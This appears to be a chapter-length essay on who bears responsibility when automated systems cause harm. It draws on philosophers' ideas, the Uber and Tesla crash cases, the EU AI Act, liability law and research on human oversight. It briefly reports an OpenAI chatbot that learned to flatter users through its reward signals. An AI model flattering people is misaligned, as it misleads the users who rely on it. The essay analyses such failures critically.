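The philosopher Andreas Matthias suggested in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it may be unfair to blame anyone for what some machines do. He starts from the ordinary idea that people are responsible for a machine's actions only if they can control and predict them. A machine that learns from experience changes its own behaviour after its makers have finished with it. Neither the makers nor the operator can then predict what it will do, so neither has enough control to deserve the blame. Society can either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

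The Uber crash is a poor example of this gap. Uber's perception software had probably learned from data how to recognise objects, and perhaps nobody could have predicted that it would classify Herzberg as a vehicle one moment and a bicycle the next. But people wrote the rule that discarded her earlier positions and chose the one-second wait. Uber also expected its unfinished software to make mistakes, which is why it put an operator in the car.

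OpenAI's flattering chatbot comes closer to Matthias's responsibility gap, since no line of code made it flatter people and OpenAI's tests missed the problem. But OpenAI chose the reward signals and released the model despite its testers' unease. A developer who can't predict what a model will do can still be responsible for releasing it anyway. The gap seems real for actions that no reasonable test would have revealed, but those are probably a small share of the actions nobody predicted.

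Helen Nissenbaum, who studies the ethics of technology, described a common difficulty in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people contribute to a system, each may have done or known too little to seem responsible for the result. She called this the problem of "many hands", a phrase from political theory. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Other obstacles she named included treating bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer.

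Uber's own repairs show how many hands there were in Tempe:

| What Uber had decided | Effect that night | What Uber changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Discard an object's earlier positions when its classification changes | The software couldn't predict Herzberg's path | It keeps the earlier positions |
| Wait one second before braking in an emergency | The car lost most of its last 1.2 seconds | It no longer waits |
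| Brake hard only if that would prevent a collision | The car planned only a gradual slowdown | It brakes hard even to soften a collision |
| Switch off the Volvo's own emergency braking | In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of the crash | The system stays on |
| Use one operator instead of two | Nobody else was watching the road, or Vasquez | Two people ride in each car |
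| Check videos of operators only rarely | Vasquez's long glances went unnoticed | A camera sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor |

Different people probably made these decisions, and there were good arguments for several of them. For instance, Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes couldn't handle commands from two systems at once. Engineers solved both problems after the crash. Uber also simulated the crash with its newer software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and missed Herzberg.

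When many people contribute to a failure, it is hard to find one person to punish, but that doesn't prevent a court from holding the organisation responsible, since all six decisions were Uber's. Nissenbaum wanted software producers to pay for the harm their software causes even if nobody can show that they were careless. American regulators have tried a different remedy in share trading, where they require the lead developers of an algorithm to register by name.

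### Moral crumple zones

When many people could be blamed for a failure, the blame often falls on whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the loss of Air France flight 447. Much of the public criticism fell on the two pilots, although the designers had decided when the computers would hand control to them.

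The pilots of the first 737 MAX to crash would be an even clearer case, since Boeing relied on them to counteract software they had never heard of. Vasquez is a less clear case because she had three weeks of training, knew that the software made mistakes, and broke a rule whose purpose was obvious. But Elish's idea still applies to operators who are partly at fault, as long as they bear more of the blame than their control over events justifies. Vasquez controlled one of the last defences against a crash but had no control over the decisions in the table, and she was the only person convicted of a crime. By that standard, the prosecution made her a crumple zone, even if she deserved to answer for her part.

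The Florida verdict, by contrast, held Tesla liable even though the driver admitted he had been looking for his phone. Tesla must pay $243 million unless its appeal succeeds. Whether a human operator takes the blame for a system's failure therefore depends partly on which evidence reaches the court.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, set out two conditions for people to be in control of a machine that acts on its own, neither of which requires them to watch it.

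The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour should differ accordingly. The *tracing* condition requires that, for anything the system does, at least one of the people who designed or operated it is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it might have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others could justly hold them responsible for those effects.

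Suppose the clothes shop's manager wants to refund customers only when they have returned their clothes. The original program relied on the courier's code. On the night the code changed, it stopped matching the manager's reason for giving refunds, so the program failed to track that reason. The repaired program doesn't pay until the warehouse has scanned the parcel. The manager knows what the program does and accepts that a wrong refund is the shop's fault, which satisfies tracing. The shop now has meaningful control over this part of its refunds, even at two in the morning when everybody is asleep.

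Uber's car failed the tracking test even with someone in the driver's seat. A person crossing a road is an excellent reason to slow down, whether or not there is a crossing, but the software treated the pedestrian differently because she wasn't at one. Tracing is harder to judge, because many people understood part of the system but perhaps nobody understood enough of it. Vasquez, the operator, understood some of the car's weaknesses and had learned that she should watch, but she was poorly placed to counter the effect of hours of uneventful watching. At headquarters, the head of operations was also the safety manager, and Uber had no formal safety plan that brought all the risks together.

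These conditions are useful because they direct attention to the design, but they are hard to apply to a real product. The shop's program might track the manager's reasons perfectly but not a customer's good reason for a late return, so somebody has to decide whose reasons count. A company could also satisfy tracing on paper by naming one employee as responsible and sending them on a course, which would create another crumple zone. That danger is smaller if the employee has the power to delay a release.

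### Records of who changed what

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, thinks philosophers have exaggerated how hard it is to trace responsibility for AI, because people make software and can record how they made it. In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), she argues that developers should keep secure records of every change to the code and training data, including who made it, when and why. They should also record the tests they ran before release and log what the system does in use. A court can then ask whether the company took proper care, without having to understand every number inside a neural network, just as auditors can check a firm's accounts without knowing how the accountant's brain works.

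A well-run software team already keeps most of these records. The shop's version history would show that the line relying on the courier's code was correct when the programmer wrote it, which is as important for fairness as knowing the programmer's name.

The two car crashes support Bryson's argument but also show a weakness in it. Uber's data let investigators follow the software's classifications to a tenth of a second. But Uber kept poor records of its own supervision. It couldn't document how often its managers had checked the videos of operators, because it kept a record only when they found an offence.

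In the Florida case, Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data didn't exist. An independent researcher recovered the data, and in October 2025 the judge imposed sanctions for violations that Electrek quotes as "willful" and "deliberate." A company that may have to pay damages has a reason to hide or destroy evidence, so records held only by the developer are an unreliable basis for accountability. Investigators or regulators need a right to see those records, and the penalties for destroying them must exceed the benefit.

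Even complete records don't settle who should have acted differently. They might show that an engineer proposed the one-second wait, that a colleague approved it, and that tests found fewer false alarms, but whether this was careless depends on the legal standard.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has tried to set one for AI. Its AI Act puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a place in education or medical treatment. It divides responsibility between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. Three of its articles cover most of the work of oversight:

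| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Developer | Build the system so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop it | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; August 2028 for those in regulated products |
| 26, duties of deployers | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it; monitor use; keep logs for at least six months; suspend use and report if the system seems dangerous | As for article 14 |
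| 72, monitoring after sale | Developer | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, following a written plan | Commission guidance on the plan due by 2 September 2027 |

The duties in articles 14 and 26 were due to begin in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them a few days beforehand through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay applies to most of the high-risk duties in the Act's third chapter, which doesn't contain article 72. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission no longer has to issue a compulsory template for monitoring plans and will publish guidance instead, but developers must still have a plan and follow it.

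Article 14 is mainly about watching and stepping in. The people who oversee a system must be able to notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and stop it "in a safe state". For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must usually confirm each match separately before the deployer acts on it. The second check adds less protection if both people look at the same blurred photograph.

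Article 72 covers oversight that no individual person overseeing a system can do. A pattern of errors may be visible only in data from hundreds of deployers, and only the developer can collect that data and correct the model. Article 20 requires developers to correct, disable or withdraw a system that breaks the rules.

All these duties fall on organisations. An employee who oversees a hiring program has no obligations of their own under the Act. This is a reasonable defence against crumple zones, where a person is blamed for failures they had little control over, but an employer can still discipline the employee and national criminal law still applies.

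The Act leaves out much of the software that people oversee. Cars and aircraft come mainly under their own approval rules. The clothes shop's refund program doesn't count as AI because it follows rules that programmers wrote. An AI agent doing the same job would count, but it would be very unlikely to be classed as high-risk.

### Who pays for a missing update?

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers far more software, because it applies to products in general. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Nissenbaum called for much the same rule in 1996.

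The directive treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a car or over the internet. Under the previous rules, from 1985, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that the defect didn't exist when it sold the product. That defence no longer covers defects caused by the manufacturer's own software updates, or by its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. So a company that sells a networked door lock, learns that strangers can open it and does nothing may be liable for losses from a burglary. If it supplies a fix and the owner doesn't install it, the company is generally not liable for the resulting harm.

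The directive also addresses two of the problems in the car cases. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them and leave them to divide it among themselves, so shared responsibility no longer prevents compensation. A court can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, so a company that claims the data don't exist is more likely to have to pay.

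Under these rules, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. The clothes shop couldn't recover its £24,000 this way, and PocketOS couldn't have claimed for its deleted database. A person has no claim either if a program unfairly refuses them a loan. For harms like that, the main protection is the human overseer described in article 14.

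### Can overseers do what the rules expect?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviews 41 policies from around the world on how public bodies may use algorithms. Some forbid computers from making decisions alone. Others emphasise that officials must be free to override the computer, and others demand that human involvement be "meaningful".

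Green compared the policies' assumptions with research on how people use algorithms' advice. A ban on fully automated decisions achieves little if an official just approves each one. Officials who are free to override an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases, and their own prejudices can make the results less fair. Policies that require meaningful involvement often rely on explanations or training, and neither reliably helps people tell good advice from bad.

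Green's more serious criticism is that the rules can do harm. An agency that might have hesitated to buy a doubtful algorithm can feel justified in buying it if an official has to sign off on the results. If the algorithm then treats people badly, the agency and the seller can blame the official. Green wants agencies to prove beforehand that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned human oversight works, and to submit the evidence for public review. His own evidence comes from many separate studies, most of them experiments rather than observations of the 41 policies in action. He therefore shows that the policies rest on a doubtful assumption, but he doesn't measure how often each one fails.

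The European Commission's own researchers later tested that assumption. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received recommendations from an ordinary system that discriminated, and others from one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

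The participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so human oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, though the participants' own prejudices still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system. The decisions in the experiment had no consequences for real applicants, and a bank with a strict policy might get better results. But an employer that wants fair decisions would evidently gain more from correcting the software than from telling staff to monitor it.

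One reason for the result may be that discrimination is almost impossible to see in a single case. Suppose a program recommends 50 per cent of the men who apply for a job and 40 per cent of equally qualified women. A reviewer who sees ten of each will find on average five men and four women recommended, which could easily be luck. Among 500 men and 500 women, the same bias would produce 250 recommendations against 200, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in 500 times. An analyst could find this in the records in an afternoon, but a reviewer handling one application at a time would miss it however carefully they worked.

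### In defence of oversight rules

Supporters of article 14 can answer that the overseer is only one of the Act's safeguards. The Act also requires developers to manage risks, check their data, keep records and test for accuracy, and it describes human oversight as a protection against the risks that remain. It also requires developers to design systems that people can stop. Knight Capital's losses show what can happen when a company has no rule for stopping its software, and some companies would surely not build in a way to stop it unless the law required them to.

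People can also review a decision well under the right conditions, such as when an applicant complains about a refused loan. The applicant brings the reviewer one case, a reason to think something went wrong, and often facts the program lacked. Looking for rare mistakes among thousands of decisions that look fine is a very different job. Green's evidence is much stronger against rules that rely on constant vigilance than against a right to have a competent person reconsider a decision.

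The rules would be easier to defend if regulators could tell whether a company was obeying them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of checking. The first is a checklist, which might cover whether the overseer has had suitable training, whether they know about the tendency to trust the system too much, and whether there is a stop button. A checklist is easy to use, but oversight that doesn't work can pass it. Uber would have done well on such a list in March 2018. It trained its operators for three weeks, taught them the software's limitations, and gave them a red knob that switched it off. A sentence about complacency on a training slide would have been enough to meet the item on trusting the system too much.

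The alternative is to test whether overseers catch errors. This needs people who know how to run experiments, and the results may not hold in another workplace or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing where its results are unclear. They also warn that, until concrete standards exist, a company could defend almost any arrangement as compliant, while small firms may avoid AI altogether because they can't tell whether they are obeying the law.

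The number of trials needed is also an obstacle. To be 95 per cent confident that a clerk catches at least 95 per cent of errors, an employer would have to plant 59 errors and see the clerk catch every one. If mistakes normally occur once in 1,000 decisions and the employer plants them at that rate, the test would take 59,000 decisions, or 590 days for a clerk who reviews 100 a day. The employer could finish in a week by planting errors more densely, but people notice errors more easily when they are common, so the clerk would do better in the test than on the job.
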